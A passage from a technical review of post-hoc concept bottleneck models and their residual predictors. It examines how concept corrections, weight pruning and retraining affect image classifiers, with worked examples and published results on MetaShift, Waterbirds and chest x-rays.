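| CheXpert | Detect whether a chest x-ray has any finding | 13 labels, such as fracture and pneumonia |
| MIMIC-CXR | The same, with x-rays from another hospital | The same 13 |

The residual slightly improved average performance and had no significant effect on the steepness of the curves, as Laguna and colleagues had expected. The logit formula makes this result plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the residual changes the ranking of inputs that the corrections start from.

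The choice of datasets also limits the result. Laguna and colleagues say they picked cases where the plain PCBM had responded poorly to corrections, although it had responded well on AwA2. If the plain PCBM barely responds to corrections, adding a residual can hardly weaken that response further.

On the synthetic data, corrections made the PCBM worse, and adding the residual didn't solve this. On the x-rays, corrections to either version helped slightly, did nothing or did harm. This is surprising because the true values of 13 specific findings should reveal a lot about whether an x-ray has any finding.

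Laguna and colleagues suggest that leakage may be responsible. A predicted score of 0.7 for one concept may also carry information about a concept missing from the bottleneck, and replacing the score with 1 erases that information. A residual could supply the same information from the embedding, but the scores still contained it when the residual was trained, so supplying it again would not have reduced the loss.

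Both versions responded less well to corrections than a network that Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned for this purpose. They kept the layers that produce the embedding fixed, edited embeddings to match the true values of a random half of the concepts, and trained the later layers to classify the edited embeddings correctly. On MIMIC-CXR, the original network didn't benefit from corrections, but the fine-tuned one benefited more than an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

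This method needs some of the task's own inputs to have concept labels. Corrections still helped with about 50 labelled examples on a version of the synthetic data with a complete concept set. The fine-tuned network has no bottleneck, so it has no concept weights to read.

Corrections can improve accuracy even when the residual contains information about the named concepts, so a gain in accuracy doesn't rule out this overlap. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) found such gains on CIFAR-100, bird images and knee x-rays.

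### When a correction makes the prediction worse

Suppose the correct output for an image is 1, and it comes entirely from one concept with a weight of 1 and a true value of 1. The model gives the concept a score of 0.4, and the residual has learned to add 0.6 for images like this, so the output is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. If a user corrects the score to 1, the residual still adds the 0.6 that the score was missing, so the output becomes 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.36.

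More generally, let w be the concept's weight, e the amount by which its score falls short of the true value, and ρ the fraction of the resulting shortfall, we, that the residual makes up. If everything else in the prediction is right, the squared error is

(1 − ρ)²w²e² before the correction and ρ²w²e² after it.

The correction therefore helps only if ρ is less than ½. It fixes the mistake completely at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 1, as in the example, it turns a perfect prediction into a wrong one.

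The value of ρ depends on why the score is wrong. Glare can distort the whole embedding, which pushes the residual and the concept branch off in the same direction and makes ρ negative. For input D, the concept branch falls short by 0.8 and the residual by 0.16, so ρ is −0.2. The correction reduces the total shortfall from 0.96 to 0.16.

By contrast, a poorly learned concept vector can miss information elsewhere in the embedding. The residual can use that information to make up for the low score, which makes ρ positive. A PCBM-h is well suited to learning this compensation because the residual is trained to reduce the errors of a concept branch that is already fixed. Changing the embedding instead of the score wouldn't prevent double counting, because the residual would keep the compensation it had learned from other directions.

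These two situations look the same to a user because the displayed score is too low in both, and the list of concept weights doesn't show whether the residual has compensated for it.

The harm is harder to see in classification. Raising a logit from 1 to 1.6 improves the prediction for a photograph that does show a table. But suppose the model gives many photographs a logit of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%, and 73% of them do show tables. If corrections raise all these logits to 1.6, the predicted probability rises to 83% and the average cross-entropy loss rises from 0.58 to 0.61. Accuracy doesn't change, because the model still predicts "table" for every photograph.

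Correcting a concept can also make the output worse even when there is no residual. Suppose two concepts each have a weight of 1. The first has a true value of 1 and a score of 0.4, and the second has a true value of 0 and a score of 0.6. The errors cancel, so the output is 1, the correct value. Correcting only the first concept raises the output to 1.6, and correcting both returns it to 1. A test that corrects every concept would therefore miss the error caused by correcting only some of them.

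### Harm in hybrids that learn both parts together

Verghese and colleagues define the harm of a set of corrections as the average loss after them minus the average loss before them, with the residual unchanged. They call the harm "partial" if some concepts remain uncorrected and "endpoint" if none do.

Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for a harmless residual. The first is that the residual contains all the information about the class that the image has and the concepts lack, and the second is that the information about each named concept is in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues prove in their main theorem that a model can meet the second condition exactly and come as close as you like to the first, and still have arbitrarily large intervention harm.

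The proof uses a known concept C and a hidden factor U, which are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct output is C + bU, where b is greater than 1. The residual stores whether U differs from the predicted concept, rather than U itself, and the model recovers U by comparing the residual with the predicted concept.

Suppose that b = 10, C = 1 and U = 0, and the model wrongly predicts C as 0. The residual is 0 because U matches the predicted concept. The model correctly computes U as 0 and outputs 0 instead of 1, for a squared error of 1. When a user corrects the concept to 1, the residual stays at 0, so the model now computes U as 1, to match the corrected concept. It outputs 1 + 10 = 11, and the squared error rises to 100. If the model gets the concept wrong 10% of the time, correcting every error raises the average squared error from 0.1 to 10.

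This construction can't occur in a PCBM-h, which adds the outputs of its two branches and so can't use a concept score to decode the residual. Correcting C would change the output by C's weight times the change in its score, and would not change U's contribution.

But adding the branches doesn't rule out harm, as Verghese and colleagues found in their experiments. Their bird models used a frozen CLIP backbone, a linear residual with 32 outputs, and a final linear layer that added the contributions of the concepts and the residual. The main difference from a PCBM-h is that they trained the concept predictor, the residual and the final layer together, using concept labels for the task's own images.

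They trained these models on 80 sets of 50 attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average cross-entropy loss by 0.0198, a small effect equivalent to multiplying the probability of the correct species by about 0.98 on a typical image. The harm was greater when the attributes left more uncertainty about the species.

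In synthetic experiments with five known concepts, Verghese and colleagues checked every possible order of corrections. When the model had no special training, 84% of the orders included a point where the result was worse than with no correction at all.

Double-counting is a reason to expect similar harm in a PCBM-h, but these experiments don't measure how large the effect would be there. When all parts learn together, the concept predictor and the residual can adapt to each other. In a PCBM-h, only the residual can adapt, and the concept vectors often come from other images, so their errors may be larger.

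### Training a model to accept corrections

Verghese and colleagues tried adding two terms to the training loss. The endpoint loss penalises errors that remain when all the concepts have their true values, as in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiments. The monotonic loss takes a random set of corrected concepts, corrects one more, and penalises any increase in the loss.

| Training of the bird models | Endpoint harm | Largest partial harm | Orders with a harmful partial state |
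| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoint loss only | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% |
| Endpoint and monotonic losses | not given here | 0.0004 | 51.4% |

The endpoint loss made complete corrections helpful on average, but most orders of correction still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from a partial correction by more than 90%, while accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78%. Verghese and colleagues conclude that the two losses work best together.

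Lai and colleagues repeated the bird experiment and also found less harm with the monotonic loss in all 80 concept sets. But the models trained with it made worse predictions in all 80, with higher cross-entropy loss before, during and after the corrections. Harm is the cross-entropy loss after a correction minus the cross-entropy loss before it, so a worse initial prediction can lower the harm.

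A model can also reduce harm by responding less to every correction. To isolate this effect, Lai and colleagues froze the starting logits, the concept predictions and the residual, and trained only the weights that turn corrections into logit changes. With the monotonic loss, single corrections did 8.5% as much harm as without it, but brought only 9.3% of the benefit. Scaling down the corrections had nearly the same average effect.

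Of their experiments, this one is the closest to a PCBM-h, because the residual can't adapt to the corrections. It suggests that learning a separate set of weights for corrections, without changing the original predictions, would mostly make a PCBM-h less responsive.

Retraining the residual of a PCBM-h to accept corrections involves a similar trade-off. The residual receives the same embedding whether or not a user has corrected a score, so it has to make the same contribution in both cases. Suppose a fraction m of the training examples have corrected scores. For the squared error above, the best compromise is

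ρ = 1 − m.

With m = 0.75, the residual covers a quarter of the shortfall. In the example with a score of 0.4, where the right answer is 1, the output is 0.55 before the correction and 1.15 after it. The correction now helps, but the uncorrected prediction, which used to be perfect, is much worse. This training would also require concept labels for some of the task's images.

Marcou and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off by adjusting the residual when a user corrects a concept. Their model, the Res-SCBM, uses a joint Gaussian distribution to learn how the concept logits and the residual's values vary together. After a correction, the model updates the residual to its expected values given the corrected concept. If the concept and the residual are uncorrelated, the residual doesn't change.

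They tested the model on birds with 22 concepts, using residuals with 20 and 500 dimensions. They trained each size with and without an endpoint loss:

| Residual dimensions | Without the endpoint loss | With the endpoint loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Accuracy rises with corrections | Accuracy rises strongly |
| 500 | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy rises strongly |

Concept accuracy changed similarly in all four models, so the models differed in how much the corrected concepts influenced the species prediction. Updating the residual without the endpoint loss was evidently not enough to keep the large model responsive to corrections.

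The residual of a PCBM-h is also large, with 1,024 inputs for the CLIP backbone in the original experiments, but it can't make the model unresponsive to corrections in the same way. When the concept and residual parts are trained together, the final layer can give the concepts little weight and rely on the residual. In a PCBM-h, the concept weights are fixed before the residual is trained, so a correction always moves the logits by the same amount as in the PCBM.

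Correcting a concept can shift the logits and still leave the predicted class unchanged if the residual contribution is large. If the residual puts the wrong class ahead by 5, a correction that shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.8 won't change the prediction.

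## What happens when a user edits the concept weights to change the whole model?

Editing a concept weight changes the model's behaviour on every future input, but in a PCBM-h the residual predictor can keep using the same concept. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed misleading concepts in ten experiments, their best edit raised average accuracy by 9.3 percentage points in the PCBM and 5.8 in the PCBM-h. Two later attempts to repeat the experiments found either no gain or a loss, so the benefit of such edits is uncertain even without a residual predictor.

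### Pruning and normalising

The simplest edit is pruning, which sets the weight of one concept for one class to zero. If the weight was w and an image's score for that concept is s, pruning subtracts ws from the class's logit. In the toy table detector, pruning "dog" has these effects on the three photographs, all of which show tables:

| Input | PCBM before | PCBM after | PCBM-h before | PCBM-h after |
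| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, table with a dog | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.95 | 2.15 |
| B, table without a dog | −0.50 | 0.30 | −0.85 | −0.05 |
| C, side view without a dog | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The pruned PCBM recognises all three tables. The pruned hybrid still misses B, because the residual predictor subtracts 0.5 for the missing dog. For B, pruning gives the same logits as correcting its dog score to zero, but pruning also applies to photographs nobody has looked at yet.

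Pruning a large weight leaves the class with less total weight than before, which can put it at a disadvantage against the other classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore tried a second edit, which prunes and then scales up the weights that remain. If P is the set of pruned concepts and R the set of remaining ones, the new weight of each concept i in R is

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ · (1 + Σ_P |w| / Σ_R |w|).

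This keeps the sum of the absolute weights the same as before the edit. For simplicity, they edited only positive weights.

In the toy model, the scaling factor is 1 + 0.8/1.0 = 1.8, so the weight on "flat top" rises from 1.0 to 1.8. The concept branch now gives B a logit of 1.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. Adding the residual's −0.35 leaves 0.19, so the hybrid recognises the table. The larger weight on "flat top" outweighs the 0.5 that the residual still subtracts for the missing dog. Better accuracy after normalising therefore does not prove that the model has stopped using the pruned concept.

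The edit also has to come after the residual is trained. Suppose you prune "dog" first and then retrain the residual on the original photographs without a penalty. A hybrid with two linear branches can represent any linear probe, whatever its concept weights are, so training restores the original total weights. If the best total weight for "dog" on those photographs is 1.3, the residual's weight on "dog" rises from 0.5 to 1.3, and every logit returns to its value before the edit. The L2 penalty that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used would limit this, because the larger residual weight adds 0.01 × (1.3² − 0.5²) = 0.014 to the loss. The retrained model would recover only part of the false association.

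### The MetaShift experiments

MetaShift is a collection of photographs grouped by which things appear together in them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used it to build ten scenarios in which the surroundings of one class differ between training and testing. In one scenario, every training photograph of a bed also contains a cat, and every test photograph of a bed contains a dog. The model chooses among five classes in each scenario, either airplane, bed, car, cow and keyboard, or beach, computer, motorcycle, stove and table.

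The researchers assumed the misleading concept was known and pruned it only for the shifted class. In the bed scenario, they set the weight of "cat" for the class "bed" to zero. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on images from the test distribution. Users who need to edit a model often don't have such images.

The published descriptions of the set-up conflict. The main text gives the backbone as a variant of ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers, while an appendix gives it as the smaller ResNet18. One appendix lists 50 training images per class and a penalty strength of 0.002, and another lists 100 images and 0.05. The average accuracies were:

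| | PCBM | PCBM-h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.656 | 0.657 |
| Pruned | 0.686 | 0.672 |
| Pruned and normalised | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| Fine-tuned on the test distribution | 0.859 | 0.861 |

For the PCBM, pruning and normalising gained 0.093, which is 46% of the 0.202 gained by fine-tuning. For the hybrid, it gained 0.058 out of 0.190, or 31%. (The hybrid's 0.190 doesn't match the accuracies in the table, which differ by 0.204. It does match the results for the individual scenarios, where the fine-tuned hybrid averages 0.845.)

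Yuksekgonul and colleagues expected the hybrid to gain less than the PCBM, since information about the pruned concept may remain in the residual. The toy model shows how this can happen, but the ten scenarios are weak evidence that it did. The hybrid gained less in six scenarios, more in three and the same in one. The average difference is 0.035, with a standard error of about 0.019, so chance could account for it. The scenarios also aren't fully independent, because four of them concern tables.

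The accuracies seem to cover only the shifted class. In eight scenarios, every accuracy is a multiple of 0.02, as it would be with 50 test images, and the figures for cars and cows fit test sets of 39 and 36 images. One photograph therefore changes the accuracy by two or three percentage points. Accuracy on one class also can't detect harm to the other four, since a model that labeled every photograph a table would score 100% in the table scenarios.

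This matters most for normalising, which scales up the shifted class's remaining weights and accounts for about 70% of the total gain in both models. When tables appear with books in training and with dogs in testing, the pruned and normalised PCBM reached 0.78, while the fine-tuned one reached 0.72. The edited hybrid also beat its fine-tuned version, by 0.76 to 0.68. The edited models probably scored higher because they predict "table" more readily, as it would be surprising if a simple rescaling improved the recognition of tables more than training on the right photographs did.

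Before any edit, the residual made no difference to average accuracy, although it had added 16 points on CIFAR-100. This average hides large effects in both directions. The residual improved accuracy in six scenarios, by up to 14 points, and reduced it in three. The largest reduction was for keyboards, which appear with dogs in training and with cats in testing:

| Keyboard scenario | Unedited | Pruned | Pruned and normalised | Fine-tuned |
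| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCBM | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| PCBM-h | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

Before editing, the PCBM recognised 31 of 50 keyboards and the hybrid only 20, so the residual must have learned something that held for the training photographs but not for the test photographs. Editing the concept weights raised accuracy by 0.16 for the hybrid and 0.10 for the PCBM. The edited hybrid still recognised only 28 keyboards, fewer than the unedited PCBM, so deleting the residual would have helped more than editing the weights.

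The edited PCBM also scored higher on average, at 0.750 against 0.713 for the edited hybrid, so for photographs of the shifted class, a user would generally have done better to drop the residual predictor and edit the PCBM alone.

### The user study

People usually don't know in advance which concept is misleading, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues asked 30 volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, to edit models in nine new MetaShift scenarios. Each volunteer saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the shifted class, then chose which concepts to prune. The volunteers did not know what the training photographs had in common, and did not see any accuracies until they had finished.

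On average, users pruned 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds. For comparison, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly pruned the same number of concepts from the top ten. They also tried greedy pruning, which uses the test labels to find the concept whose removal helps most, removes it and repeats.

| Accuracy on the shifted class | PCBM | PCBM-h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.620 | 0.642 |
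| Random pruning | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Pruning by users | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| Greedy pruning | 0.740 | 0.766 |
| Fine-tuned on the test distribution | 0.824 | 0.856 |

All 30 volunteers improved accuracy on average across the scenarios, and eight improved it in every one. Random pruning reduced accuracy, so the benefit came from the volunteers' choices. In a scenario where all the training photographs of cars included snow, users' edits raised the hybrid's accuracy on cars from 0.640 to 0.807 and its accuracy on all five classes from 0.784 to 0.816. With equal numbers of test images per class, the improvement on cars alone would raise overall accuracy by 0.033. It rose by 0.032, so average accuracy on the other four classes barely fell. In this scenario, at least, the benefit didn't come mainly from predicting cars more often.

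This time, the hybrid gained nearly as much as the PCBM, 0.094 against 0.099. One reason may be that its residual had little influence. In three of the nine scenarios, the two models had exactly the same accuracy on the shifted class before any edit. One of these was a keyboard scenario with cats in the training photographs, where users' edits raised accuracy from 0.52 to about 0.79 in both models. A weak residual would produce equal accuracies, though they don't prove that the models made the same predictions.

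The models in the user study had a CLIP backbone and concepts from text, whereas the earlier experiments used a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and concepts learned from example images. On CIFAR, the text concepts had left less for the residual to recover. The volunteers also removed three or four concepts instead of one, and a larger change in the logits is more likely to overcome the residual's contribution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed all of this at once, so we can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered. The near-equal gains show that a residual need not block edits, though a strong one still might.

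### Failed attempts to repeat the edits

Midavaine and colleagues did not confirm the benefits of editing in their reproduction, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues call very detailed in the notes to their own code. Midavaine and colleagues reported that pruning a known misleading concept raised accuracy from 0.8637 to 0.8639, a difference of one image in 5,000. Pruning and normalising gave 0.8638.

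Their own user study went worse:

| | Accuracy of the PCBM |
| --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.822 |
| Random pruning | 0.741 |
| Pruning by users | 0.733 |
| Greedy pruning | 0.747 |

The volunteers did slightly worse than random choice, but bad choices can't be the main explanation for the loss, since greedy pruning also lost 7.5 points. That model apparently needed most of its ten strongest concepts.

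All these figures are for the PCBM. The presentation includes the hybrid in the sound experiments but gives no editing results for it. The reproduction casts doubt on whether pruning helps at all, but does not show whether it helps a hybrid less than a PCBM.

Several differences could have contributed. The released code, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* by the GitHub user dgcnz, runs six scenarios with one random seed and a CLIP backbone, whereas Yuksekgonul and colleagues used ten scenarios and a backbone trained on ImageNet. The accuracy measure may also differ. The unedited accuracy of 0.86 is far above the original 0.66 for the shifted class and closer to what the original models achieved on all five classes together. If the new figures cover all five classes, an improvement on one class counts for a fifth as much. But the original gain of 0.093 would still appear as 0.019,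 so averaging over the classes can't explain a gain of almost zero.

Alternatively, the misleading concepts may have had hardly any weight before pruning. The elastic-net penalty sets many weights to zero, and a CLIP backbone might have led the model to rely on other concepts. Pruning would then remove almost nothing and the normalising factor would be close to 1, which would fit the three nearly identical accuracies. This explanation wouldn't account for the user study, because the volunteers chose from concepts with large weights.

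*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes a second failed attempt on six MetaShift scenarios. The model was again linear and had no residual, but it was much sparser, with about ten concepts per class. Pruning reduced its average accuracy over all five classes from 0.850 to 0.781 and didn't improve it in any scenario. The individual classes show what went wrong when beds appeared with cats in training and with dogs in testing:

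| Class | Before pruning "cat" | After pruning "cat" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airplane | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Bed | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Car | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Cow | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Keyboard | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The unedited model recognised 78% of the test photographs of beds, which contained dogs, so the paper's explanation that the model had relied entirely on cats to recognise beds can't be quite right. The "cat" score may also increase when a dog is present, since concept vectors for related things overlap. Pruning "cat" would then remove evidence present in the test photographs too.

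A weight can also act like a constant added to a class's logit, because CLIP gives nearly every pairing of an image and a word a positive score. On CIFAR-10, the concept scores in the same paper, measured as 100 times the cosine similarity, average 15, and 90% of them lie between 11 and 19. Suppose the "cat" score is 17 when a cat is present and 13 when it isn't, and its weight for "bed" is 0.5. The concept then adds 8.5 to the "bed" logit with a cat and 6.5 without one. Pruning it subtracts at least 6.5 from the "bed" logit of every photograph, although the cat's presence accounts for only 2. The other classes' logits stay the same, so the model predicts one of those classes instead, which would explain why it recognised no beds and why accuracy on keyboards rose.

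If this is the cause, a user can easily correct for it by adding the pruned concept's average contribution to the class's constant. The class then keeps its average logit and loses only the part of the concept's contribution that varied from image to image. Normalising compensates less precisely because it scales the remaining weights without considering how large their concept scores are.

*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* instead proposes a model that adds up a separate curve for each concept. Pruning reduced this model's accuracy less, but average accuracy still fell from 0.848 to 0.831, and accuracy on beds fell from 0.87 to 0.82.

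### Retraining after removal

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why removing concepts can fail. The remaining concepts may carry some of the same information, so the model can still use it. Or the model may have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it never learned enough from the useful ones.

They tested both removal and retraining on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training images, most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land, so a model can do well by recognising the background. Test images with the usual pairing reversed reveal whether it does this. The main measure is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst. They also used a version of MetaShift in which the model distinguishes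 cats from dogs and the misleading cue is an indoor or outdoor setting.

Ordinary retraining can bring the problem back. After users removed "beach", "harbor" and "lake" from a PCBM trained on Waterbirds, the retrained model began using "water" as a sign of a waterbird and "bamboo" as a sign of a landbird. Backgrounds still helped predict the labels in the training images, and the concept bank still contained other words for those backgrounds.

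Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore changes the training data as well as the concepts. It uses the scores of the removed concepts to estimate which images contain the misleading cue, and then gives more weight to images that break the association. To calculate the weights, it makes a copy of the dataset in which it shuffles the class labels, so that scores and classes are unrelated. It then trains a classifier η to distinguish the shuffled pairs of scores and labels from the real ones. An image with removed-concept scores v and class y gets the weight

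u = η(v, y) / (1 − η(v, y)),

where η(v, y) is the estimated probability that the pair came from the shuffled data.

Suppose half the training birds are waterbirds, and 95% of the birds of each kind have their usual background. Waterbirds over water make up 47.5% of the real data but 25% of the shuffled data, so a perfect classifier would give each one a weight of 0.25/0.475 = 0.53. Waterbirds over land make up 2.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each gets a weight of 10. After weighting, all four combinations of bird and background count equally, and the background no longer helps predict the bird.

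Very large weights can make training unstable because a few images dominate it. CBDebug therefore also blends some of the low-weight images with a picture of a removed concept, such as bamboo, while keeping the class label. For a PCBM, it then retrains only the final linear layer. Six computer science students chose the concepts to remove, with these results:

| PCBM accuracy, % | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group |
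| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 63.5 | 25.8 | 92.9 | 84.5 |
| Concepts removed | 61.2 | 13.9 | 89.0 | 73.9 |
| Removed, then ordinary retraining | 66.9 | 33.2 | 93.1 | 84.4 |
| CBDebug, weighting only | 80.0 | 55.6 | 93.1 | 87.3 |
| CBDebug, weighting and blending | 73.6 | 51.9 | 93.4 | 89.3 |

Removal alone lowered worst-group accuracy on both datasets. CBDebug doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, although the weighting produced most of the gain and the blending slightly reduced it. The full method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and the students agreed only about half the time on which concepts to choose for the PCBM.

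*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models* supports retraining. Removing the background concepts from a linear concept model cut its overall accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.8% to 50.0%. Refitting the model with only the bird concepts raised accuracy to 71.6%, even without reweighting the images.

CBDebug still achieved higher worst-group accuracy than the original model when Enouen and Galhotra replaced the students with a language model that judged each concept from its name. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour and the misleading cue was gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

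The PCBM used with CBDebug had no residual, but the approach could suit a hybrid. Retraining a residual on the original images would restore the false association. With the reweighted images, neither branch can reduce the training loss by relying on the background. You could therefore retrain the concept branch on the reweighted images, freeze it, and then retrain the residual on the same images. Unlike pruning, this requires the training data. CBDebug also treats a concept as misleading for the whole task, so it doesn't directly handle a concept like "cat" that is misleading for beds but useful for cats.

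### Edits that reach the residual

Without training data, you can still remove a concept from both branches by changing the weights directly. For one class, let r be the residual's weights and c the vector of the pruned concept. The edit

r̃ = r − (r · c / ‖c‖²) c

removes the part of r that points along c. In the toy model, it changes the residual's weights from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0, 0.9). If you also prune "dog" in the concept branch, the contributions for B are

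- concept branch: 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30
- residual predictor: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15

The logit is 0.45, so the hybrid recognises the table with a probability of 61%. Unlike normalising, this edit gets the right answer without increasing any other weight, and the dog entry no longer affects the logit.

You can get the same result by editing only the concept branch. The effective weight of "dog" is the displayed 0.8 plus the residual's 0.5, so setting the displayed weight to −0.5 instead of 0 makes the total zero. B's logit is again 0.45. But anyone who then read the concept weights would think that the model treated a dog as evidence against a table.

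Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried neither edit. Repeating their ten scenarios with the concept's direction deleted from the residual would directly test their explanation for the hybrid's smaller gains. If leftover information in the residual is the cause, most of the gap between the hybrid's gains and the PCBM's should disappear.

Even after you prune a concept and clean the residual, the model can still use that concept's direction if concept vectors overlap. Suppose "dog" has the vector (1, 0) and "cat" has (0.6, 0.8), and "cat" has a weight of 0.5 for some class. An image with the embedding (1, 0) is purely "dog", but its "cat" score is 0.6, so "cat" still adds 0.3 to that class's logit after both edits to remove "dog".

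To remove this as well, you can erase the direction from the embedding before either branch receives it:

f̃(x) = f(x) − s(x)c,

where s(x) is the image's score for the erased concept. The "dog" image becomes (0, 0) and adds nothing. But an image that is purely "cat" changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and its "cat" score falls from 1 to 0.64. Erasing also affects every class, including any that should depend on dogs. Pruning and cleaning the residual for a single class avoids that damage.

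A more far-reaching option is to edit the backbone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work that changes an image network's internal weights so that it treats a snowy road as an ordinary road. The simplest version of the idea changes one layer. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix V, and k is the input that represents snow, the layer's output for snow is Vk. To replace this with v*, the output for plain road, you can use

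V′ = V + (v* − Vk)kᵀ / ‖k‖².

V′ maps k to exactly v* and leaves the output unchanged for any input perpendicular to k. In a PCBM-h, this edit would change the embedding that both branches use. The model learned its concept vectors and weights from the old embeddings, so you would have to check that the concept scores still meant the same thing.

You can also switch off parts of the backbone. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced COAR, a method that estimates how removing each component of a network, such as a convolution filter (a small pattern detector), would change a prediction. An accompanying article, *Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, explains how to use these estimates to find filters whose removal helps a neglected group without hurting the others. Removing such filters improved accuracy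 for the worst group on Waterbirds and CelebA and left average accuracy unchanged. One of the two edits removed 210 of the network's 22,720 filters. The method needs a few labelled examples from the neglected group, but no one has to name the misleading concept.

Editing a network can have side effects that don't show up in tests on familiar images. *Edit at your own risk* (2023) examined edited image classifiers under unfamiliar conditions and found that editing tends to make them less robust, by an amount that depends on the method and the layer.

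Deleting a direction also removes a concept only to the extent that the concept vector matches it. Schmalwasser and colleagues warn that the match can be poor when the vector comes from images that look different from the task's images. If the vector for "dog" has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the true dog direction, deleting it leaves √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 87% of the true direction's length. Both branches could then detect dogs almost as well as before, while a user reading the edited weights would think they had stopped.

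Even with a perfect concept vector, deleting a concept leaves behind other features that tend to occur with it. Suppose dogs in the toy model's photographs often lie on wooden floors, so photographs with dogs score 0.4 higher on wood grain on average. After you delete "dog" from both branches, the wood-grain weight of 0.9 still adds an average of 0.36 more to the logit for photographs with dogs than for those without. You could delete wood grain too, but it is also evidence of a table. Without it, the logit for C would fall from 0.84 to 0.12, and the model would only just recognise the table.

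## Can the residual be kept small, or replaced by more concepts?

You can shrink the residual of a PCBM-h with a penalty or keep it out of the concept span, but this usually lowers accuracy because the fixed concept weights can't adjust to compensate. Two newer models replace the residual with extra concepts. The more accurate one nearly matches a linear probe, but it appears to describe each image with hundreds of concepts, so its accuracy is little evidence that those concepts mean what their names suggest.

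### Penalising the residual's weights

The simplest way to keep the residual small is to strengthen the L2 penalty that the PCBM-h already has, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues set to a strength of 0.01. Raising the strength to 1 in the toy table detector would increase the penalty from 0.011 to 1.1, more than the loss from guessing, so training would shrink the weights. As the strength increases, the weights approach zero and the hybrid becomes the PCBM again, except for the residual's constants.

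The L2 penalty depends on the size of the weights, not their effect on the logits. If one entry of the embedding typically varies by 1 and another by 0.1, the same change in a logit requires ten times the weight on the second entry, which has 100 times the penalty. A strong L2 penalty therefore pushes the residual toward directions where the embeddings vary a lot, whether or not the concepts already cover them.

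Yuksekgonul and colleagues suggest that future work could limit the residual with the regulariser from PIE, the model that combines readable curves with decision trees. Wang and colleagues train PIE by minimising

average of L(g(x) + κ(x), y) + λ₁J₁(g) + λ₂J₂(κ),

where g is the sum of the curves and κ is the sum of the trees. J₁ can remove whole features from the readable part. J₂ counts the leaves of the trees, which are the end points that hold their output values, and adds the squares of those values.

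With the concept weights of a PCBM-h already fixed, J₁ is a constant and has no effect. J₂ also loses its first part, since a linear residual has no leaves to count. The squared leaf values can carry over in two ways, because they are both the trees' adjustable parameters and their outputs. Penalising the squared parameters gives the L2 penalty that the PCBM-h already has. Penalising the squared outputs gives

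μ · average of r(f(x))²,

where μ is the strength. This version measures how far the residual moves the logits, so it treats the two embedding entries above equally.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that reducing the black box's share by penalising it alone loses considerable accuracy. On a dataset of Parkinson's symptoms, changing λ₂ mainly affected the prediction error, while the readable part's share of the explained variation depended more on λ₁ and rose when λ₁ was weaker. On a dataset about electricity grids, restricting the readable part to eight features reduced its share from 82% to 33%, but the error stayed at 0.045 because the trees accounted for the variation it no longer explained.

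The elastic-net penalty on the concept branch corresponds to λ₁. A less sparse concept branch may therefore reduce the need for a residual with less loss of accuracy, but you have to choose its sparsity before you fix the concept weights.

### Penalising changed predictions

Debot and Marra penalise the side channel for changing the model's predictions. For each training image, their loss is

L(p, y) + α · (concept loss) + β · D(p, p̄),

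where p is the model's usual set of class probabilities and p̄ is the set it produces when a value that doesn't depend on the image replaces the side channel. D measures how different the two are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Debot and Marra learn the replacement value during training, which takes less computation than averaging over the training images.

D compares probabilities, so it also penalises changes that leave the predicted class the same. For example, it would penalise a residual that doubled every logit, even though this never changes the predicted class.

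The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on the CelebA photographs. Debot and Marra's most accurate Linear Residual Model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. In the penalised model, the largest weights for "young" were on named concepts such as "gray hair", not on unnamed side-channel entries. The penalised models also gained more accuracy than the unpenalised ones when Debot and Marra corrected the models' concept predictions.

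Much of that benefit may not carry over to a PCBM-h, because its concept weights are fixed. In Debot and Marra's models, the concept weights could grow as the side channel shrank. In a PCBM-h, the penalty can make a concept correction more effective only by shrinking the residual that counteracts it.

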